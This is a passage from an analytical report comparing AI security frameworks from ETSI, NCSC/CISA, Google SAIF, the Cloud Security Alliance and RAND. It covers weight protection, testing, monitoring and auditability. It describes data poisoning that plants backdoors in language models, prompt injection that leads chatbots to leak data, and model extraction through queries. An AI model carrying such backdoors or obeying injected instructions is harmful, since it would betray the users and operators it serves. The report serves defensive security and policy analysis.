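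This method has large gaps, because it works only after someone notices and reports the poisoned page. The reporter may not know when the attacker changed the page, and copies of the text may have spread to other addresses. A developer that bought a ready-made dataset may not know when the pages were collected. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the origin of data is not always known and want developers to document where it isn't. From that record, a developer can at least see how much of its training set it could not check.

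It would be better to catch the poison before training. Booth and colleagues make this a high-priority task and list methods such as filtering and anomaly detection. Curry and Beanish say that poisoning often appears as statistical anomalies, and suggest automated alerts for changes such as a sudden rise in missing values. This may work for a small table of figures, but it looks much less promising for a large language model, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, far too few to shift an average. A filter that judges each document separately might catch pages of gibberish, but probably not poison written in normal prose.

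### Limiting what an attacker can do

Limiting permissions is the most dependable of the shared practices because it does not require anyone to recognise an attack. If a chatbot can look up only the orders of the customer who is logged in, a successful prompt injection cannot make it reveal other customers' orders. NCSC and CISA likewise advise developers to restrict what components can do when they are able to trigger actions, such as changing files. Google has added a separate SAIF control that applies the same idea to agents.

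Access limits should apply to people as well as programs. Booth and colleagues recommend that staff have only indirect access to model weights. An employee who can send questions to a model but cannot copy its weights is much less useful to a thief. Booth and colleagues also ask developers to consider preventing all human access to the weights, and they list further options such as encryption, requiring several people to authorise an action, and keeping the weights on computers with no network connection. ETSI asks for less, requiring only "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential.

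Limits on outside users mainly defend against extraction attacks. ETSI suggests capping how fast anyone can query a model. If an attack takes a million queries, a limit of 60 a minute makes it last about 12 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But an attacker with ten accounts could finish in just over a day, so the limit works best when the developer also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike.

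### Testing and monitoring

The frameworks ask developers to test the model and the software around it before release by attacking them. NCSC and CISA mention benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. ETSI requires Developers to assess the security of everything they release. System Operators must then run their own tests with the Developer's support, because a model that is safe on its own may be unsafe once a company connects it to its customer database. ETSI also recommends independent testers, who are less likely to share the builders' assumptions.

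Testing can find weaknesses to prompt injection, evasion and data extraction while they are still fairly easy to fix. It is poor at finding backdoors. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. A cleverer search would do better, but passing ordinary tests is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

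Booth and colleagues also want developers to include adversarial examples in the training data, so that the model learns to handle them. This ought to help most with the kinds of attack the developer already knows about. They also advise retesting whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source.

After release, organisations keep logs and watch for changes. Logs can help them detect several kinds of attack. A burst of oddly similar queries may be an attempt at extraction, and a bot that suddenly sends data to a new address may have followed an injected instruction. A slow change in a model's answers could come from poisoned user feedback, or from something innocent, such as customers asking about new products. ETSI requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. Investigators can still use unanalysed logs to work out what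 happened after an attack, but nobody will have used them to stop it.

Monitoring also creates a risk, because people type private matters into chatbots and a complete record of their prompts would be valuable to a thief. NCSC and CISA tell organisations to monitor inputs in line with privacy requirements and to keep their logs confidential. The frameworks give little guidance on how much to keep, and a small company may reasonably store less than an investigator would like.

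### Updates and incidents

A model is harder to update than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug in a web application by changing a few lines, but retraining a model can be expensive and can change behaviour unrelated to the problem. ETSI allows for this by requiring Developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. The quickest remedy may be to change something around the model, for example by removing its access to a tool.

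Updates can also break a customer's security. A company may test its chatbot against one version of a rented model, and the supplier may then replace that version overnight. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs new tests, and recommends that Developers give System Operators early access and keep versions separate. NCSC and CISA give similar advice but also recommend automatic updates by default. These aims can conflict. Automatic updates make sense for fixing a flaw in a software library, but a company would usually be wiser to test a model change first.

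Incident planning means deciding in advance who will respond to a successful attack, how they will contain the damage and how they will restore service. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to write and test incident and recovery plans. NCSC and CISA add offline backups and trained responders, and expect suppliers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

AI complicates recovery. After an ordinary break-in, a company can restore its files from a backup made before the intruder arrived. If a model was poisoned during training, however, its backup may contain the same backdoor. ETSI recommends that organisations be able to restore a "known good state", but to identify one they need to know when the poisoned data was added, which again depends on records of data sources. Theft is worse, because a company can change a stolen password but cannot recall stolen weights.

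Booth and colleagues therefore ask developers to set criteria in advance for abandoning a model or returning to an earlier version. They also ask developers to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means. For the company with the chatbot, that could mean having enough human staff to answer customers for a few days. CoSAI has published a separate incident response framework. According to OASIS Open, it includes instructions for responding to data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, and guidance on forensic investigation for systems with agents.

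### What crosswalk studies have found

A crosswalk matches the contents of one framework to those of another. Companies use crosswalks to avoid repeating work, and researchers use them to see how much frameworks agree. None of the published crosswalks described here includes EN 304 223, and most cover AI governance in general rather than security.

West, Hubbard and Friedman compared several documents for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, and sorted their contents under the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage). They separated detailed operational frameworks, such as Singapore's AI Verify and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, from broad statements such as the Bletchley Declaration, and concluded that the two kinds complement each other. This method makes a large field manageable, but NIST's framework is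 also one of the documents compared, so it was bound to fit the categories well. The table above is biased towards EN 304 223 in the same way.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a study of AI in transport systems, takes a more mechanical approach. It breaks three documents into 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from NIST's risk framework. The researchers labelled each obligation by a fixed procedure and used the pattern of results from three tests to decide whether each candidate pair matched. They then merged the 154 obligations into 12 controls, each linked to the original clauses. Other researchers can repeat this process and see where they disagree. But assigning the labels still takes human judgement, and a single control that replaces a dozen obligations inevitably loses detail.

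The Cloud Security Alliance produced the crosswalk closest to AI security. For each of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance rated how well another framework covers it. "No gap" means the other framework has an equivalent, and "full gap" means it has none. Bregkou gives the results for five frameworks.

| Framework | Alliance's rating | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
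| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | Highest | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | High | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| NIST's risk framework and its generative AI profile | Lower | 7% | 48% | 45% |

The percentages are more useful than the ratings. AIUC-1 has a full gap for 42% of the controls and the AI Act for 34%, yet AIUC-1 gets the better rating. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern subjects such as physical security and staffing, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. Without those 97, AIUC-1 would have no gap for 47% of the remaining controls and a full gap for only 5%. That is a fair argument, but NIST gets the lowest rating even though Bregkou says it also deliberately left infrastructure security to its other publications.

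The comparison also measures only how much of the matrix appears in other frameworks. It ignores anything they contain that the matrix lacks, so it can't reveal gaps in the alliance's own product. The alliance has an interest in the result because it also runs a certification scheme based on the matrix.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks match controls but pay too little attention to differences in legal status, in whom the rules govern and in what counts as a risk. The more general the heading, the easier it is to match requirements that differ in substance. Risk assessment in EN 304 223, for example, mainly concerns an attacker harming the system or its data, while in the AI Act it also concerns the system harming people. A company that completed the security assessment could therefore mark the Act's requirement as met after doing only part of the work.

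### How much of the core is specific to AI

SP 800-218A gives the clearest measure of how much is new, because Booth and colleagues marked every change they made to NIST's general software framework. Of the 48 tasks, 10 come from that framework with no additions for AI, 32 come from it with AI-specific notes or recommendations added, and 6 are new.

Five of the six new tasks deal with data or weights: protecting training data, protecting model weights, checking data for poisoning, tracking where data came from, and adding adversarial examples to it. The sixth, continuous monitoring of development environments, would suit almost any software company. NIST gives high priority to four of the six new tasks but to only one of the ten that have no additions for AI, partly because it set the priorities with AI development in mind. The lower priority of the other nine does not mean that a developer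 can neglect them.

The AI Controls Matrix contains more controls for ordinary security. The 97 controls that AIUC-1 leaves to general standards make up 39% of the matrix, and only 13 controls, or 5%, belong to the matrix's domain for model security. Other domains also contain some AI-specific controls, such as one against prompt injection, so the true share is higher than 5%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* explains that the alliance labels each control as specific to AI, specific to cloud computing or relevant to both, so a company that already has good cloud security can pick out the additions.

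Even these labels are debatable, because the AI-specific content is often in the guidance and not in the control. For example, one control calls for independent assessments at least once a year, which could apply equally to a bank or hospital. The AI-specific content appears only in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which adds that the assessors should have AI expertise and use adversarial testing where it applies.

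Both counts probably overstate the ordinary share, since NIST and the alliance started from existing documents and added to them. But a review of each of the ten practices gives a similar picture. Training, inventories, supply chain checks, permissions, updates and incident plans are mostly established practices applied to new assets. Threat modelling uses an old method with a new list of attacks. Testing and monitoring change more, because the behaviour to check comes from learned weights that nobody can read like program code. Documenting data sources is the most distinctive of the ten, because few other kinds of software can acquire a hidden flaw from a web page copied months earlier.

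A company with good general security therefore already has much of what it needs. A company without it should probably start there, because a thief who can log in to the server and copy the weights doesn't need an AI-specific attack.

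## Where does their advice differ?

The frameworks differ most over how strongly to protect model weights. ETSI lets each developer judge what protection is proportionate, while RAND (2024), a US research organisation, describes five levels of defence for five kinds of attacker. The frameworks also differ in how they arrange their advice, which systems they cover, and whether they deal with subjects such as disposal and harmful content.

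### Stages, parts, outcomes and rankings

NCSC and CISA arrange their advice by lifecycle because security often comes second when developers work quickly, and the agencies want it to be a core requirement throughout. ETSI also arranges its advice by lifecycle. This arrangement works less well for a company that joins the lifecycle partway through. Suppose a retailer rents a finished model for its chatbot and turns to the "Secure Deployment" phase of EN 304 223. It finds one principle, about informing and supporting users, and a short note mentioning pre-deployment testing. The retailer must also test the system, write an incident plan and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but ETSI puts those duties under "Secure Development", which a company that doesn't develop models might well skip.

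SAIF starts from the parts of an AI system because Google wrote it for the engineers who build and defend these systems. For each control, Curry and Beanish list the risks it addresses and who should implement it, so an engineer with a particular worry can find the right control quickly. Cleaning training data, for instance, is the model creator's job and addresses poisoning and the use of unauthorised data. But a framework organised by parts has no obvious place for events, such as selling a model or shutting it down. This may be why SAIF has no control for disposing of an old model, although Curry and Beanish do suggest deleting users' data automatically after a set time.

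NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the basis for its AI profile, lists outcomes, such as having an up-to-date inventory, and leaves the method to the organisation. RAND explains that general security frameworks have moved towards this approach because it lets organisations fit security to their own needs. But two organisations can follow the same framework and still differ widely on how much security is enough. For example, a company could truthfully report that it controls access to its model whether it uses a shared password or a guarded room.

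OWASP's ranking helps a small team decide what to do first, but the team can easily forget risks that fall off the list. Model theft was tenth in the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition has no entry by that name, though it covers copying a model through repeated queries under "unbounded consumption". This makes sense for OWASP's readers, most of whom probably rent their models. But a company that trains its own could work through all ten entries without considering that someone might break in and copy the weights.

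Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem. They rate several frameworks on seven subjects, including supply chains, systems of several agents, and content safety. They give NIST's attack report a full "yes" only for covering the lifecycle, OWASP a full "yes" only for AI security, and Cisco's own new framework a full "yes" on all seven. Cisco sells AI security products, and some of the ratings are harsh. For example, OWASP gets a "no" for content safety although its 2025 list has an entry on misinformation.

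Cisco's framework instead starts from the attacker's goals, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. That should help a red team plan its tests, but a small company would need a ranking to know where to begin. It would probably do better to plan with a lifecycle document and then check the plan against OWASP's list, since different things are easy to miss in each.

### Which systems they cover

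The Joint Guidelines cover every kind of machine learning, from spam filters to large language models, but exclude systems whose rules a person wrote. For example, they apply to a model that a bank trains to spot suspicious payments, but not to a rule that blocks all payments above £10,000 from new accounts. The distinction is sensible because a hand-written rule has no training data for an attacker to poison.

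ETSI defines an AI system more loosely, as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for goals that people set. The definition does not mention learning, so taken literally it would include the bank's rule. This matters little in practice because many of the provisions concern training data, models or prompts, which the rule does not have.

ETSI also states that the standard is not designed for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. It gives no further reason, though a system that is never deployed has no customers to harm. But a university team might build a model for a paper and release it a year later, when it could be too late to record when the team copied each web page. NCSC and CISA avoid this problem by advising access controls in research and development as well as in deployment.

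Open-source models get a more awkward treatment. ETSI counts their creators as Developers but warns that some of the Developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models. The standard does not list which ones, and refers readers to ETSI's implementation guide for more information. Some are easy to guess:

- A developer cannot limit how often people query copies of a model on their own computers.
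- It can publish a security update but cannot make anyone install it.
- It has no reason to keep the weights confidential after publishing them.

Other provisions fit open models at least as well as closed ones. Published hashes matter more when copies of a model spread across many websites, and users still need training data records to check for poisoning.

RAND leaves openly released models out of its security levels because guarding particular copies of something the public already has serves no purpose. This reasoning holds for theft, the only threat RAND set out to address, but an attacker can still tamper with a copy. RAND advises developers to consider, before releasing a model, whether its risks justify controlling access, since nobody can reverse the release afterwards.

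### Subjects that only some frameworks treat

ETSI gives secure disposal its own phase, with only two provisions. An organisation that transfers a model or training data to someone else must involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of those assets. One that shuts a system down must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". Oddly, the shutdown provision does not mention the model's weights. A cautious company would delete them too, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. NCSC and CISA mention decommissioning only in their advice on technical debt, where they ask organisations to consider risks to similar systems in future.

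Disposal can also hinder a later investigation. Suppose a company retires a model, deletes everything connected with it, and then learns that a web page in its training data was poisoned. If the company built a newer model from the old one, it can no longer check whether the poison carried over. It would do better to delete the sensitive data but keep the list of web addresses and dates. ETSI does not discuss this conflict.

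Using AI to automate defence was one of the six elements of SAIF in 2023. Google reasoned that attackers would probably use AI to increase the scale of their attacks. None of SAIF's 24 current controls is specifically about using AI for defence, but it is a main subject of NIST's draft profile. NCSC and CISA warn that AI makes new automated attacks possible, but neither they nor ETSI recommend AI as a defence, presumably because their documents are about protecting AI systems, not using AI to protect other systems. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues thought the subject deserved more attention, and ranked research into AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance among the field's priorities.

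ETSI devotes a full principle to human oversight, while NCSC and CISA mention it only briefly. ETSI recommends that organisations make oversight possible and design systems whose outputs people can easily assess. Only organisations that count oversight as one of their defences must build and verify technical measures to support it. This condition is useful because a company might claim that staff check every refund its chatbot proposes, but the check offers little protection if an employee sees only an "approve" button and has 400 refunds to review in a morning.

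ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. NCSC and CISA do not ask for a published policy, but they advise organisations to give security researchers consent to look for flaws and report them. Consent matters because researchers who fear a lawsuit may not report what they find. An organisation could do both. Neither document settles whether a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules counts as a vulnerability, so a good policy should make this clear.

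### How strongly to protect model weights

ETSI's one-sentence provision on weights requires Developers to give "proportionate protections" to any weights or training data that might be confidential. ETSI does not explain what the protections should be proportionate to. It comes closest in a provision on risk management, where it tells System Operators to choose controls based on considerations that include cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance".

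NCSC and CISA are a little more specific and distinguish between an attacker who acquires the weights and one who reconstructs a model's abilities by querying it. They recommend standard cybersecurity practice against the first and controls on the query interface against the second. They let each organisation decide how strong its protection should be, because that depends on how it uses the model and who might attack it.

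RAND chose fixed levels because it thought flexibility was wrong for the most advanced models. A company can reasonably decide how much to spend on preventing a theft that would harm only itself, but when a stolen model could endanger the public, a single security team's judgement affects people who had no say in it. Several AI companies had also promised security in proportion to their models' risks without defining concrete measures, and RAND wanted to give them and policymakers a common scale.

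RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and national security officials. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. A defence generally belongs to the level for the weakest attackers who could carry out the attack it is meant to stop, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-backed groups, so defences against them appear only in the top two levels.

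| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access limits, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
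| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at level 4, one of the stronger measures, slows theft by capping how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. An intruder could copy them in less than half an hour over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, even if the intruder controls all the software. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

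The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough, and RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

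### Recent work on the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what would make it possible by 2028 or 2029. A task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies published this preliminary draft in March 2026. Its other planned outputs include a roadmap and working prototypes (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

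The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could move to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The laboratory would develop and train its models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only code that the laboratory had tested and signed. Each enclave would have a physical limit on how much data could leave it, and staff would have to carry anything larger on encrypted drives.

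This would be a severe burden. Training one model across several sites requires moving huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it might become infeasible. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Today's AI chips also fall short, partly because their makers do not design them to withstand physical attacks.

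Screening outside data is another unsolved problem. The draft requires a laboratory to isolate all such data until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it for attacks, but it acknowledges that the best available detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. People probably also could not review a training set of trillions of words.

A laboratory cannot serve the public from an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If the laboratory also wanted to sell access, it would need a copy of the model outside the isolated network, and thieves would likely target that copy.

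Gekker and colleagues' experts gave high priority to two technologies that might reduce this problem. They ranked confidential computing, in which hardware shields data while a computer is using it, fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. In 2024, RAND described confidential computing as promising but not ready for production. Products are starting to appear, though some are still largely unproven. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a specification from the company OPAQUE whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

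A company can copy some of a laboratory's work without access to the weights by training its own model on the answers of the laboratory's stronger one, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based companies of doing this to leading US models. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, although limits on queries might.

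*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five levels to the methods that make AI systems better, which rivals can also steal. An employee can give away a training method in a short conversation, without having to copy a huge file of weights. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which researchers who are used to discussing their work freely would be reluctant to accept.

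### Why a chatbot company and a frontier laboratory need different answers

A retailer might spend £20,000 adapting a free, openly released model to answer questions about its products. A thief who copied the adapted weights would gain little beyond what anyone can download. The main danger is that the model has memorised customers' details from old support conversations. Multifactor login, encryption and a short list of people with access would be reasonable protection, which puts the retailer at about level 1 or 2. Eight independent layers of security would cost far more than the model is worth.

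A laboratory with one of the world's most capable models is in a different position. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old. A thief avoids that cost and can then run the stolen model cheaply, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks to those of openly released models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. The laboratory's own risk tolerance is a poor guide to how much security it needs, because other people would bear much of the harm. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, likewise argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security, although AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

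The case for level 5 rests on what might happen, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. Leaks have occurred, and RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of known thefts is only weak reassurance, since many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI and Anthropic also remain far from level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that puts both companies at or just below level 3.

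ETSI's phrase "proportionate protections" is defensible in a baseline that must suit both a retailer and an AI laboratory, but it gives the laboratory almost no guidance. ETSI could keep the phrase and add a scale like RAND's to show which protections are proportionate against different attackers. This would add no burden for the retailer and would make it harder for a laboratory to call weak security proportionate.

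### National differences

The Western agencies differ from China's TC260 more in what they cover than in how they view the threats. NCSC and CISA leave tests for safety and fairness out of the Joint Guidelines, although they call cybersecurity a precondition for both. TC260 puts attacks, harmful content and social risks in one framework, perhaps partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

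If a chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice without an attacker being involved, EN 304 223 recommends little beyond telling users about the system's limitations, while a framework like TC260's covers such advice. Cisco's framework, developed outside China, also covers both security and harmful content. Chang and colleagues include 25 categories of harmful content in it because, they argue, one attack can involve both, such as when an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also extracting private training data.

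Under the combined approach, a company could claim to follow the framework while putting most of its effort into filtering content and guarding its weights badly. Countries also disagree far more about which content is harmful than about whether theft is bad, so a narrow security standard like ETSI's is easier to adopt across countries with different speech laws.

The work on level 5 is harder to apply in some countries than in others. Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's control catalogue, NSA specifications and the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms, so a laboratory in Paris or London would need local equivalents. RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign governments, but warns that laboratories will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Such a service could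 use state power to get into the building, and neither ETSI nor NCSC and CISA offer advice on this threat.

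## Are the requirements precise enough to check?

An outsider can usually check whether an organisation has done something that EN 304 223 requires, such as testing a model before release, but often can't tell whether it was done well enough. The Joint Guidelines and SAIF are even less precise. The AI Controls Matrix is more detailed, but it also lets organisations set many of their own criteria for passing.

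### Four ways to write a requirement

The Joint Guidelines describe what a good organisation does. For instance, the advice on records begins "You document", so an organisation with poor records doesn't match the description but hasn't broken a rule.

ETSI gives much the same advice but uses a different verb, saying that Developers "shall" document how they operate and manage their models, datasets and prompts. As in the UK Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules allow "must" only in quotations. "Can" is weaker than "shall" or "should" because it only states that something is possible. For example, ETSI states that Developers "can" make their log of changes to system prompts available to operators and users, so refusing a customer's request for the log is not a failure to conform.

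SAIF briefly describes each of its controls, such as red teaming. That may be enough for an engineer who already knows how to do the work, but it gives an auditor little to check against. For each control, the AI Controls Matrix provides implementation guidance, auditing guidance, and self-assessment questions for suppliers.

### Counting "shall" and "should"

EN 304 223 has 72 numbered provisions, counting each sub-provision (such as 5.1.1-1.1) separately. Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's board, gives the same total in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*. The table sorts the provisions by their verbs, excluding headings and notes. Each provision counts once, even if it places duties on two parties, so the number of separate duties is higher.

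| Phase | Only "shall" | Both | Only "should" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Development | 21 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Deployment | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| End of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All phases | 45 | 4 | 23 | 72 |

About two thirds of the provisions (49 of 72) contain at least one requirement. Of the 15 provisions under the principles on human oversight, testing and monitoring, 11 contain only recommendations ("should"). All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, as are 11 of the 13 on protecting assets and infrastructure.

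ETSI is strict about inventories, plans and policies, and more lenient about the work that would show whether the defences are effective. For example, it recommends using independent security testers but does not require it. Cost may be part of the reason, since a small firm could struggle to find or pay for outside testers with the right skills. But a large AI company has no such difficulty, and the recommendation is the same for both.

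### What the wording leaves open

Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to check. Developers and System Operators must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and anyone can look for it on their websites. Developers must also release cryptographic hashes for the model components they supply. But ETSI doesn't name a hash algorithm, so a developer could publish MD5 hashes, which are weak, and still claim to conform.

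Many other requirements depend on an adjective or adverb. An organisation must make a "thorough" assessment before it decides to create an AI system, keep a "comprehensive" inventory, protect confidential weights in a "proportionate" way and "regularly" review its security training. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos) explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk and the needs of the system. A company that rates its own risk as low can therefore choose to review its training only once a year.

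ETSI requires organisations to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure their models and data. Read literally, this requirement is met once a company has identified the measures, even if it never installs them. A company that didn't install them would still fail other provisions, such as the one on protecting sensitive data from unauthorised access. But an auditor working through the standard line by line could mark this requirement as met after seeing only a list of measures.

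The widest gap is in the provision that tells System Operators to weigh the cost of controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance". Suppose an operator finds that its chatbot might reveal customers' order histories, and that a fix would cost £30,000. If its risk tolerance is high, it can put up a warning notice instead. An auditor could check that the operator wrote its tolerance down beforehand and kept to it, but would find it much harder to argue that the tolerance itself was too high, because ETSI sets no upper limit.

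ETSI's requirement that Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks is too strong to be a useful test. Nobody can currently ensure this for a language model that reads untrusted text, because no known defence reliably stops prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges in a later provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An auditor would have to read "withstand" as something like "make a serious attempt to withstand", and auditors will differ over what counts as serious.

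### One demand in four documents

Suppose a firm is about to release a language model for customer-service chatbots. All four documents call for testing the model's security first, but they differ in what the firm would have to show and the minimum it could do to comply.

| Document | Demand | Evidence that would show compliance | What a lax firm could get away with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Guidelines | "Appropriate and effective" security evaluation before release, such as benchmarking and red teaming | A report, dated before the release, that covers the likely attacks | One public benchmark, and the firm's own opinion that it was enough |
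| EN 304 223 | Testing of everything released, as part of a security assessment process | The written process, and test records for the exact version released | A few well-known attacks, run by the people who built the model |
| SAIF | Red teaming and adversarial testing | Attack plans, results and a list of fixes, though Google doesn't prescribe these | An afternoon's attempts by one employee |
| AI Controls Matrix | A testing strategy with criteria for accepting new versions | The strategy, the criteria, and results that meet them | Criteria so easy that almost any model would pass |

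The number of attempts makes a large difference. Suppose the firm tries 20 prompt injections and none works. If such attacks succeeded 14% of the time, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20, so the firm can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 14%. If it tries 300 and none works, it can rule out anything much above 1%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are a random sample of the attacks the model will face. Real attackers look for whatever works, so the true risk is probably higher. Yet either test would satisfy ETSI's wording.

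The firm might also find that half of its attacks succeed. ETSI sets no pass mark and doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model that does badly. Developers must tell System Operators about threats that they "cannot" resolve, but a firm that could fix a flaw and prefers to meet its launch date might argue that this rule doesn't apply. ETSI only recommends sharing test findings more generally. It also only recommends checking whether a model's outputs let people reverse-engineer its private parts or training data, and whether those outputs give users "unintended influence over the system", though both checks bear directly on real attacks.

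The System Operator's own tests before deployment could also reveal the flaw, but ETSI is no more specific about those tests.

A firm using the AI Controls Matrix could also set a low standard, but it would have to write it down, so a customer or auditor could object to a threshold such as "blocks at least 10 of 20 known attacks". The matrix also has a control for periodic penetration testing by independent third parties, whereas ETSI only recommends independent testers. "Periodic" is vague too, but an auditor would at least expect to see a contract and a report from someone outside the firm.

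The references in EN 304 223 add little detail on testing. ETSI lists seven documents under the testing principle, including the Joint Guidelines and a guide to SAIF, which are at least as vague. None of the seven is necessary for conformance. ETSI has a 2024 report on the security testing of AI, TR 104 066, but the standard doesn't cite it. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), written by the chair of the committee that wrote the standard, uses the report as an example of work on evaluation.

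### Tools for checking

A company can declare that it follows EN 304 223 without asking anyone else. Mueck argues that a buyer no longer has to trust a manufacturer's vaguely documented product, because compliance with the standard means the buyer "can be sure" that the manufacturer has taken key design principles into account. The buyer can be sure only if someone competent has checked.

**TS 104 216** is meant to provide the method for checking the requirements. ETSI wrote in December 2025 that it "provides guidance" on evaluating AI systems, but a month later techUK described it as "currently in development". ETSI's May article *A world first* (2026) promotes the standard's implementation guide and its mappings to other frameworks but doesn't mention TS 104 216. ETSI still hadn't finished TS 104 216 in June 2026 and does not appear to have published it since, so its method isn't known.

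ETSI's earlier baseline security standard for smart home devices, which also grew out of a UK code, suggests what the method might look like. It has a companion document for assessors. The manufacturer declares which provisions it meets and explains how, and a laboratory then checks the design on paper and tests the device. Much of EN 304 223 would suit this approach. The model itself would be harder to check, because there is no settled test for resistance to prompt injection. In May 2025, Cadzow described another ETSI committee as "working out how to test AI and AI solutions".

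**The UK implementation guide** gives examples of how to meet each provision in four scenarios: a chatbot built on someone else's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation with an openly available one. Sotiropoulos suggests that organisations use the guide to design test scenarios and a test plan. But it deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity, which it leaves to standards bodies and certifiers, so a company that follows the examples has no guarantee of passing an audit. An auditor also can't fail a company for ignoring the examples, because organisations may meet a provision in other ways.

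TS 104 008, a separate specification that ETSI announced in January 2026, covers automated checks on AI systems in use. ETSI (2026) argues that occasional audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, the method turns general requirements into measurable criteria that software can monitor. This should work for some of EN 304 223, since software can check that logs exist, that a model file still matches its hash, and that no account has exceeded its query limit. But someone has to define "thorough" before software can check that an assessment was thorough.

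The argument for continuous checks also reveals a weakness in EN 304 223, which recommends but does not require retesting after a major update. A developer could test its model once, change it every month, call every change minor and keep showing customers the original report.

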